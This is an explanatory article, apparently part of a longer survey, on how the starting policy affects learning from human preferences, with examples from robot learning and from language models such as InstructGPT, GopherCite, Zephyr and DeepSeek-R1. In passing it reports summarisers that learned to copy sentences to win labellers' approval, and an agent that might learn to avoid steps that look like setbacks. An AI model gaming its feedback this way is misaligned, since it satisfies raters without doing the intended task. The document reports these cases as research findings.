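The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, plus a small layer that outputs the score, which let the researchers copy the cloned agent's weights into it. The copied network could already relate requests to what was on the screen, so it presumably had less to learn from the marks. Abramson and colleagues don't report a reward model trained from random weights, so we can't tell how many marks this saved.

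The researchers kept training the reward model to clone human play and to match images with text, and found that both helped. They also created extra examples of failure. In about a third of the episodes, software replaced either the request or the solver's words with those from another episode, so that behaviour and request no longer matched.

The policy also started from the cloned weights. The agent practised by acting freely while software replayed a recorded setter's requests in the same house. The replayed setter couldn't react, so the agent couldn't learn from the answer to a clarifying question. Cloning continued alongside the reinforcement learning, as in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues.

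### Success after each round

| Solver | All kinds of request | Building towers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | Over 70% (2021 test) | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 89% | 57% |
| After two rounds | Not tested | 72% |
| Human | About 96% | 61% |

The 70% and 89% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only approximate. When people tested both agents in 2022, the one with feedback did significantly better and finished sooner.

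More cloning would probably not have matched the gains from reinforcement learning. On a test of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, while adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. A cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters also did worse than the smaller agent trained with feedback.

The researchers also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple skills, such as lifting and counting. These agents did well on the six skills but poorly on requests that people made up, so programmed rewards can be accurate for everything they measure and still not cover most of what people ask for.

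The tower experiment tested repeated rounds of feedback. People asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the recordings. After training on these marks, the improved agent played another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. In each round, the reward model and the policy started again from the cloned weights, and the second round used the marks from both sets of episodes. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about 10,000 hours of play for one kind of task. The second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, so the second improvement may have come partly from the extra data and not only from better behaviour in the new episodes.

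Raters have plenty to mark when a cloned agent completes 28% of its towers. For example, it may fetch the right block, which they can mark as progress, and then drop it, which they can mark as an error.

Feedback improved movement much more than it improved answers to questions. Other weaknesses are that every mark counts equally and that raters may judge only the immediate effect of an action. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to avoid a step that usually looks like a setback, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

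### Why random movement is impractical on a real robot

Free exploration on real robots is "far too costly", according to *BEE* (2026), a method for improving robot policies with human corrections. Part of the problem is time. At 20 actions per second, the first two million steps of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks would take a real arm about 28 hours of continuous movement, not counting the time someone spends putting objects back.

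A robot arm would finish PEBBLE's 10,000-step exploration phase in only about eight minutes, but an arm that moves at random can hit the table or itself, so somebody has to stand by to stop it. The risk is small for a soft gripper above an empty table and greater for a robot holding a knife.

Robot researchers usually begin with demonstrations. Many now use them to fine-tune a vision-language-action model. This is a network, pretrained on recordings from many robots, that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

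### Preference pairs from corrections

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained preference pairs without asking anyone a preference query. Their method, PHIL, starts from a policy cloned from a few demonstrations. They used three to nine demonstrations for picking up a banana, and 10 to 30 for folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They tested PHIL with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, and with X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model.

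The policy plans 1.5 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan every half second. The operator wears a headset that draws the planned path in the space around the real robot. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller. While the operator steers, the policy keeps making plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out.

The software pairs each rejected plan with the robot's actual movement over the next 1.5 seconds and labels that movement as better. When the operator lets go, the software treats the latest plan as accepted and makes no pair from it. A three-second takeover that starts just as a new plan appears covers six plans, so it can produce five pairs.

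Both movements in a pair start from the same physical state, which is hard to arrange on a real robot. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, point out that a robot can't undo an action and try another under the same conditions. Their method therefore works without pairs, labelling the ten actions before each human takeover as undesirable and the human's actions as desirable. PHIL avoids the problem because the robot carries out only one of the two movements.

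PHIL has no reward model. Let $\ell(A)$ be the policy's imitation loss on a movement $A$, which is small when the policy would produce something similar. For a correction $A^+$ and a rejected plan $A^-$, training increases

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+))}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the formula separates the two. The policy becomes more likely to make the corrected movement and less likely to make the rejected one, while it continues to clone the original demonstrations. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) also derives comparisons from takeovers, but uses them to train a separate preference model, which then steers a pretrained policy without changing its weights.

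For each condition, the operator provided five episodes with corrections, and the researchers then tested the policy 25 times. Before corrections, X-VLA succeeded 32% of the time on average across three tasks and three demonstration counts. Cloning the corrections raised this to 58%, and PHIL raised it to 77%. Across all four tasks, the diffusion policy succeeded 44% of the time with cloned corrections and 70% with PHIL.

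These comparisons favour PHIL, because the cloned corrections came from operators without the preview. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tried each training method with each kind of correction, using the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. The average success rates over the four tasks were:

| Corrections | Cloning them | Training on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
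| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture | 52% | 12% |

With previewed corrections, training on preference pairs worked better than cloning, succeeding in 54% of test attempts. Cloning a mixture of corrections did almost as well, at 52%, but preference training on the same mixture succeeded only 12% of the time. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, so the difference between 52% and 54% could easily be chance, but the fall to 12% is far too large to be. This suggests that preference training depends much more than cloning does on how people make their corrections.

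Without the preview, operators often stepped in after something had gone wrong, so their corrections included backing up and trying again. Policies cloned from these corrections backed up and retried for no reason 214 times in 120 successful episodes. Policies cloned from previewed corrections did so 21 times.

### Comparing two finished attempts

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare 239 to 325 pairs of complete attempts per task, watching each pair side by side. The policy started from π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. For three of the four real tasks, the researchers also had 100 to 148 demonstrations of varying quality.

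In one version, they answered the usual question of which attempt was better overall. In the other, they made a separate choice for each of several qualities, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, or declared a tie. A single reward model learned to score each quality by name, and the policy then trained to produce attempts with high scores on all of them. The researchers tested each policy 20 times per task:

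| Task | Cloning alone | One overall preference | Separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 64% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 33% | 43% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 33% | 75% |

Training on overall preferences barely improved on cloning, even though people had recognisable attempts to compare. Collecting several times as many preferences raised the average only to 34%. Torne and colleagues attribute this to trade-offs. One robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People have no good way to decide which attempt is better, even when they can see both clearly.

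A cloned policy can make queries harder in a new way, because two competent attempts may differ in several respects at once. Asking about one quality at a time reduces this problem. People also gave answers about 1.85 times as fast this way, because they gave several per viewing. At that rate, five answers about a pair still take about 2.7 times as long as one.

People judged the robot on different qualities as its policy improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment. An interface with a fixed list of questions could miss this change.

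A person can also judge the demonstrations, before the robot has attempted anything on its own. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) recorded between 50 and 200 strokes of a remote-controlled arm peeling cucumbers, apples and potatoes. One expert rated the thickness of the peel along each stroke and the quality of the whole peel. The cloned policy could already peel, and training a small additional network on the ratings improved its performance by up to 40%. The expert gave ratings rather than comparisons, and the researchers measured the improvement with only five trials per version.

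### Comparing or correcting

| | Comparing finished attempts | Correcting an attempt as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Watches two recordings and chooses | Watches the robot and takes over |
| Skill required | Recognising better behaviour | Doing the task with the robot's controls |
| Timing | Any time after the attempts | Within moments of seeing a problem |
| What the starting policy must do | Produce attempts that differ in ways that matter | Do part of the task and move safely enough for someone to take over |

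A person correcting a robot has to be able to do the task, so the trouble that Palan and colleagues' participants had with keyboard controls can affect corrections too. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots with dexterous hands, found that takeovers often include awkward movement while the person adjusts to the robot's position, so it treats corrections as data of mixed quality. *BEE* instead learns which parts of a correction are consistent and keeps the policy close to the human's behaviour only in those parts. It averaged 91.2% on its tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

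Corrections also occupy a robot and an operator. *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to collect corrections from many people in different places at once. Many people can compare recordings at the same time, although somebody still has to run the robot to make the recordings.

On the other hand, people can use a correction to show the robot what to do next, while in a comparison they can only choose between things it has already done. This matters most when the starting policy is weak. With ten demonstrations, X-VLA never put the lemon in the drawer and closed it, though it completed 37% of the task's stages on average. After five episodes of corrections, PHIL succeeded 92% of the time. If people had only compared finished attempts, they would never have seen a complete success. They could still have preferred attempts that got further, as people presumably did with the shorts,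 which the cloned policy folded correctly only 10% of the time.

Corrections also require a policy with some minimum competence. If the policy does almost nothing right, the operator has to steer nearly all the time, which amounts to giving another demonstration.

Corrections become less useful as the policy improves. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which combines demonstrations, independent attempts and corrections on tasks such as making espresso, describes human takeovers as disruptive and uneven in quality. Takeovers can fix large mistakes, but even experts can't use them to improve subtle things such as overall speed. However, a person comparing two recordings can easily see which robot finished first.

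The kind of feedback people prefer to give may also depend on the task. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people usually preferred ranking when the robot had many possible actions, but preferred making small improvements themselves when the task was complex. The recent robot studies didn't have people try both correction and comparison with the same starting policy and amount of time, so they can't show when to switch from one to the other. A reasonable plan is to correct the robot until it can complete the task fairly often, and then use comparisons to improve how well it does so.

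## Starting language models before people compare their answers

Robots usually learn from recordings that people make for the purpose, but a language model can start from text that already exists. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a large collection of web pages and books. The pretrained model is already a policy, with the text so far as its observation and each token it adds as an action.

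A language model with random weights would write gibberish, which people couldn't usefully compare. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) chooses from 50,257 tokens at every step. If it chose at random, it would produce any particular 24-token sentence about once in $10^{113}$ attempts. Pretraining makes the text fluent and keeps it roughly on topic, but it doesn't teach the model to attempt what a person asks for. On the web, the text after a question is often more of the question, or a different question, and a pretrained model imitates that too.

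Suppose a person types, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a scratched floor. What can I do?" The invented samples below show the answers three starting models might give for people to compare. The "base" model has only been pretrained. The "prompted" model is the same network with some example conversations placed before the question. The "fine-tuned" model has been trained on example answers.

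| Starting model | First sample | Second sample | What a person can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "The scratch was there when I moved in. Any advice welcome." | "Can a landlord charge for nail holes? Who pays for a broken boiler?" | Which text reads better |
| Prompted | "Ask for a list of the repairs. What should I cook tonight?" | "You could write to your landlord and explain that the scratch is small." | The advice, though the first sample runs on into a new question |
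| Fine-tuned | "Ask for photos and a repair invoice, and dispute the charge in writing." | "Compare the floor with your move-in inventory. Ordinary wear may not count as damage." | Which advice is more useful |

A person could easily prefer one of the base model's samples, perhaps because it sounds more natural. But that preference would be irrelevant to the task, like a preference between two waving robot arms. It would train the reward model to score forum posts rather than help for tenants.

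### Pretrained text in the first queries

A base model can be a good enough start if any fluent continuation counts as an attempt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took their first samples from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In two tasks, the model, which they had first trained further on books, continued a book excerpt, and people picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In two other tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles. The software ended each text with "TL;DR:", which Reddit users write before a summary, to make a summary a likely continuation.

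The software also made GPT-2 sample likely tokens more often. It discarded continuations with no full stop in the right range and cut the others off at the full stop, so the people comparing them didn't have to read text that broke off mid-sentence.

After people had compared the first samples, the researchers trained a reward model and then the policy, both starting from GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the book tasks. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons instead made little difference. For the summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 comparisons and kept collecting them while the policy trained.

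In this kind of training, the starting policy has an influence long after the first queries. Write $\rho$ for the starting model, $\pi$ for the model in training, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for making an answer much more likely than the starting model made it. It keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text that the reward model has seen. The best possible policy under this rule is

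$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a good answer scores 1 point higher than a poor one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value the researchers used for news articles. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's ratio of good to poor answers by about 22,000. If the starting model produced the good answer a thousandth as often as the poor one, the best policy produces it 22 times as often. If the starting model produced it a millionth as often, it is still 45 times rarer than the poor one. In practice the result is worse, because the training algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model actually samples. A base model that hardly ever attempts the request is therefore a bad starting point for both the algorithm and the people answering queries.

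### Answers that people have written

The obvious remedy is to train the model on good answers first. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They didn't need to hire anyone to write demonstrations, because many users had already summarised their own posts. After filtering, the researchers had 123,169 posts with summaries, and they set aside about 5% for checking the models.

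The fine-tuned model wrote the first summaries for people to compare and supplied the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model. In later queries, people also saw summaries from newer policies, from the original users and from simpler methods. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Trained on this feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to the users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on the example summaries, the figure was 43%. Training on comparisons therefore improved on supervised training alone, but this result doesn't measure how much starting with a supervised model improved the comparisons.

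Stiennon and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm with a second network, the value function, that estimates future reward. They gave this network separate weights because sharing weights with the policy could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

In some tasks, fluent text alone is useless. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the model had to answer questions using a text-based web browser, with fixed commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. A model trained only on ordinary text wouldn't know these commands, and the browser treated any other text as an invalid action. People therefore answered questions with a graphical version of the browser while software recorded the equivalent commands. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations, and then collected about 21,500 comparisons of finished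 answers.

The comparisons improved the cloned model too. When it wrote 64 answers and the software kept the one the reward model scored highest, people preferred that answer to an ordinary one from the clone 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain, at 58%.

WebGPT's answers had to include passages quoted from the pages it visited. Nakano and colleagues considered this crucial because people could then check a claim without researching the subject themselves. The quotations made preference queries easier to answer in a way that more fluent prose could not, but a model could provide them only if it could already operate the browser.

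A poor starting model can also limit what people ask it to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted to train GPT-3 on real customers' requests, but customers rarely gave the ordinary GPT-3 direct instructions, presumably because they had learned that it didn't follow them well. The researchers therefore asked their labellers, the contractors who also judged the outputs, to write the first prompts. The labellers wrote some prompts for any task they could think of, some as an instruction with several examples, and some based on uses that customers had described when applying for access.

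The labellers also wrote example answers, and the researchers used some of these to train early versions of InstructGPT. Customers tried those versions on a public test page, and what they typed became the main source of prompts for the final project. Training on written answers first therefore gave the labellers more realistic prompts as well as better answers to compare.

For the final version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the policy on another 31,000 that needed no human labels. Most of the outputs the labellers compared came from models that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

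Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. If the labellers' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so adding a few examples to the prompt closed roughly half of the gap without any training.

### Starting from a prompt

Prompts are an attractive way to start because someone can write one in an afternoon. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) used a prompt of 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Two of the researchers wrote them without much planning. When the researchers put this text before a new request, the base model wrote the assistant's next reply in the same manner.

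The researchers then had contractors talk to pairs of models and choose the better reply each time, which gave about 6,000 comparisons. They left out models with no prompt because these would probably not have kept to the format of a conversation or stopped at the end of a reply, but they did not measure how badly an unprompted model would have done. A prompt with one conversation seemed to give worse replies than a prompt with 14.

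Contractors also had trouble telling strong models apart. They increasingly preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but rated a 52-billion-parameter model about the same as the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. So improving the starting model can also make its answers harder to compare, if telling them apart takes more care or expertise than the contractors bring to the task.

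A long prompt uses up much of the text that a model can take in at once, and the computer has to process it for every conversation. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Write $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for other text, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the one in training. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

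The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the new model, without the prompt, gives every continuation the same probability as the original model did with it. Training to reduce this divergence is different from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next, and so does a distilled model. A model fine-tuned on the list predicts text that resembles the list, which might start again from 1.

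Contractors preferred the model with the actual prompt to the distilled model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality.

The same company used this method to start a much larger project. When Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began collecting comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the distilled model with 52 billion parameters was the only one available. People talked to it about any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. This first stage produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

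The researchers did not fine-tune the models on answers that people had written. For the next 54,000 comparisons, the software used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, most often 16, to show people. The final 22,000 used replies from models that reinforcement learning had already improved, and the researchers replaced these models about once a week.

These comparisons show that a prompt can start a large project successfully, but they give little evidence of how easy the first pairs were to judge. People could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference, so the published counts exclude the pairs that people found closest. Even among 320 of the remaining comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

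DeepMind also started its assistant Sparrow from a prompt. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote an example conversation as the prompt for Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, and revised it after seeing how the model behaved. People then picked the best of several replies at each turn.

People comparing the replies could also report that all of them were poor, and the researchers trained the reward model to give those replies negative scores. Comparisons alone can't show this, because they don't set the reward's zero point.

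Glaese and colleagues used a prompted version of Chinchilla to produce the first queries. Once they had enough judgements, they fine-tuned Chinchilla on the replies that people had preferred and that followed the project's rules. They found that the fine-tuned model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the prompted one.

### Choosing examples instead of writing them

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, deliberately followed the same stages. Their model, GopherCite, had to answer questions and support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page, in a special format. No good collection of such answers existed, and paying people to write them would have been expensive.

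The researchers instead prompted Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters, with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers. Contractors marked the good ones, which gave about 5,000 examples for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps, so that the model would keep most of the original's variety. Afterwards it quoted sources word for word about 75% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned model. They repeated the process several times as the models improved.

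Contractors judged how often each version gave a plausible answer that its quotation supported. For 121 questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the results were as follows:

| Version | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompted, with generated quotations | 21% |
| Fine-tuned | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning, keeping the best of 16 answers | 67% |

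Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The prompted model failed four times out of five, but people only had to recognise its successes to build a training set. This works only if the model succeeds often enough. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, contractors would have to read about 50 million answers to find 5,000 good ones.

The table also roughly shows how fine-tuning affects the queries. If the two answers in a pair succeed or fail independently, exactly one is good in 33% of the prompted model's pairs and 46% of the fine-tuned model's. Those pairs should be the easiest to judge. Pairs of two bad answers fall from 63% to 40%. The real change is probably smaller, because two answers to the same hard question tend to fail together, but fine-tuning would still spare people from reading many pairs of bad answers.

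### Easier to judge or easier to train

A supervised start can give people answers they can judge, and it can give the training algorithm a model that can learn from those judgements. An experiment that only removes the supervised start and measures the final model does not separate these two effects.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested the second benefit separately. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations written by another language model. They then trained it on preferences between answers to about 64,000 prompts. Other models had written the answers and GPT-4 had scored them, so neither the answers nor the scores depended on Mistral's starting behaviour.

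When Tunstall and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the base model directly on the preferences, it didn't learn from them at all and performed terribly. With the fine-tuning, it became a good chat model. Both versions trained on the same preferences, so the fine-tuning must have helped the preference training itself. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would have found a base model's answers hard to compare, because nobody compared any.

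Part of the explanation may lie in the training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like the robot method PHIL, DPO has no separate reward model. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other one and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. DPO increases

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

This quantity depends only on how the two probabilities have changed since the start. Suppose the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the other becomes a hundredth as likely. Then $\Delta$ is $\log 50$, or 3.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in *Zephyr*, the quantity rises from 50% to 60%, so the training objective improves even though the model is now less likely to write either answer. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and a base model hasn't been trained to favour sensible ones. Tunstall and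 colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other training methods may work better with a base model, as the one in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments did.

A supervised start can also add faults. After training on the full set of 1.47 million conversations, the Zephyr model capitalised words incorrectly and began answers to simple questions, such as how to clean a car, by stating that it had no personal experiences. Tunstall and colleagues had to correct and filter the data. If both answers in a query share such a fault, choosing between them can't train the reward model to penalise it.

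The most direct test with human judges comes from Ziegler and colleagues. They trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, starting one set from the pretrained model and another from a model fine-tuned on example summaries. Labellers judged the final summaries, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 from each model for accuracy.

| | Reddit, pretrained start | Reddit, supervised start | News, pretrained start | News, supervised start |
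|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers preferred it | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Copied whole sentences | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |

Labellers clearly preferred the models without the supervised start. Those models mostly copied sentences from the original text, which is an easy way to be accurate. The models with a supervised start used their own words and often got names or facts wrong. But labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people, choosing the first three sentences of the original over the human summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news.

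Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers hadn't judged the quality the researchers wanted. The instructions told labellers to penalise mistakes but not copying, and labellers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the original. An automatic measure of overlap with the human summaries favoured the supervised start on both datasets. So a pretrained start gave answers that were easy to judge by a rule the researchers hadn't intended, and the models learned to satisfy that rule. The experiment is a reason not to assume that easier queries produce better training, but it didn't measure how easy the first queries were.

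Agreement rates offer another clue, though a weak one. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their labellers on 46% of Reddit queries, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues started from a supervised model on the same source of posts and agreed with their labellers 77% of the time, with two options per query. To compare the rates, we can ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement each one covers:

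| | Pretrained start (2019) | Supervised start (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers | 28% | 54% |
| Researchers with each other | 47% | 46% |

Labellers agreed with researchers much more often in the second project, but researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both. If the supervised start had made the pairs much easier to compare, agreement among researchers should have risen too. The improvement probably came from preparing the labellers better. Stiennon and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the projects differed in other ways and the 2019 figure for researchers covers both a summarising task and a book task.

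A cleaner experiment would show people pairs of responses to the same requests from each of a base model, a prompted model and a fine-tuned model. It would record how often people can't tell which response is better and how often they give the same answer when asked again. The researchers would then train the same fine-tuned model on each set of people's answers, so any difference in the results would come from the queries.

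### Readable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Some language models now learn from automatic rewards before anyone compares their answers. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, or run computer code to see whether it works. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero to reason at length before answering. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning, using fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the right layout.

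R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. The automatic rewards did not prevent this because they depended only on the final answer and the layout, regardless of whether a person could follow the reasoning.

DeepSeek therefore began training the next model, R1, by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning in a readable, conversational style, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the examples came from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the company filtered these and had people correct them, but that the exact mix of examples is unknown. This resembles GopherCite's start, where people also selected from a model's output instead of writing everything themselves.

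DeepSeek added the examples because they made the output readable and led to better performance than R1-Zero's, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the company's report. The examples therefore served both purposes of a supervised start, although people weren't yet comparing answers.

R1 then went through three more stages, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) sets out:

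1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with automatic rewards. An extra reward equals the share of words in the intended language, so a text with 180 English words out of 200 earns 0.9 when the question calls for English.
2. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the improved model and about 200,000 samples of writing, role-play and other general tasks.
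3. A final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

Reward models trained on preferences are used only in the last stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that using them became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. By then the policy had trained on roughly 800,000 selected samples, many times the number InstructGPT had trained on before people first compared its answers.

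R1-Zero's success doesn't show that projects with human judges can skip supervised fine-tuning. A program checked R1-Zero's answers, and like a scripted teacher, a program doesn't get tired or confused by what it reads. Training with one only requires that the model sometimes find a correct answer, since the algorithm can't learn from a batch of wrong answers with identical scores. A person comparing two explanations also has to be able to follow them. For many requests, such as advice about a deposit, no program can check whether the answer is right.

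Many developers keep a short supervised stage even when rewards are automatic. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys training methods for agents that search the web and write up their findings. Most of these methods began with a small set of examples that taught the agent to call its tools correctly and lay out its work, much as WebGPT's demonstrations had taught it the browser commands, although in principle they need only questions, known answers and a reliable way to check them.

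*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats R1's procedure as the standard way to train reasoning systems. It recommends keeping the first set of examples small, so that they set a format and stabilise training without fixing how the model must reason. In this approach, people compare a model's answers after it has learned to write readably and solve many problems, so each of the first pairs they see is likely to contain two competent attempts. These accounts describe research systems and a model whose maker published its method. They don't show how companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prepare their newest models for human comparison, or how many of the first pairs people are able to judge.

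## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the first pairs

Two competent attempts may be almost the same, in which case the reward model learns very little from the comparison. A researcher choosing a starting policy therefore has to check how much its samples vary as well as how good they are. The choice is often between checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training.

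### When good behaviour makes poor queries

A robot that has to hand someone a mug could start from one of three policies. An untrained policy flails. A narrow imitator, cloned from one person's recordings, always moves smoothly and holds out the mug with the handle pointing away, so its clips differ by only a centimetre or two. A varied imitator, cloned from several people's recordings, sometimes offers the handle, sometimes puts the mug on a table and sometimes spills the coffee.

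The figures below are invented. They show the share of pairs on which people choose a side for each policy, and how often that choice is right. The information formula for close pairs gives the bits per answer, and multiplying by the share of pairs answered gives the bits per pair.

| Starting policy | Pairs answered | Answers that are right | Bits per answer | Bits per pair | Pairs needed for 100 bits |
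|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.02 | About 4,200 |
| Narrow imitator | 40% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.11 | About 900 |
| Varied imitator | 90% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.48 | About 210 |

The calculation probably overrates the narrow imitator, because all of its 0.11 bits concern small differences within one way of handing over a mug. People might much prefer to take the mug by its handle, but we can't learn this from their answers if no clip shows the agent offering the handle. The reward model's scores for that movement remain guesses, however many pairs people compare.

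A query can therefore be answerable without being informative. People may quickly and consistently rate two nearly identical handovers "equal", as they would two clips of a robot lying in a heap. They may take longer to compare a slow, safe handover with a quick one that spills a drop, and disagree more, but their answers may give the reward model more information. A pilot that measured only how quickly people answered and how often they agreed could favour the narrow policy.

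### How fine-tuning reduces variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this kind of narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of language models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's diversity remained after each stage for two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct.

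| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

The Think examples came from only two other language models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, and further training on examples from more sources restored some of the lost variety. Instruct was much more varied than Think after fine-tuning, although both versions ended up about equally narrow. The earlier difference matters because the fine-tuned checkpoint would normally write the first answers for people to compare.

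In creative writing, quality can improve while variety falls. The pretrained model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, while those of the finished models amounted to fewer than three. A model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. These stories were more varied in wording but more alike in content, so a person comparing two of them might be choosing between two ways of telling much the same story.

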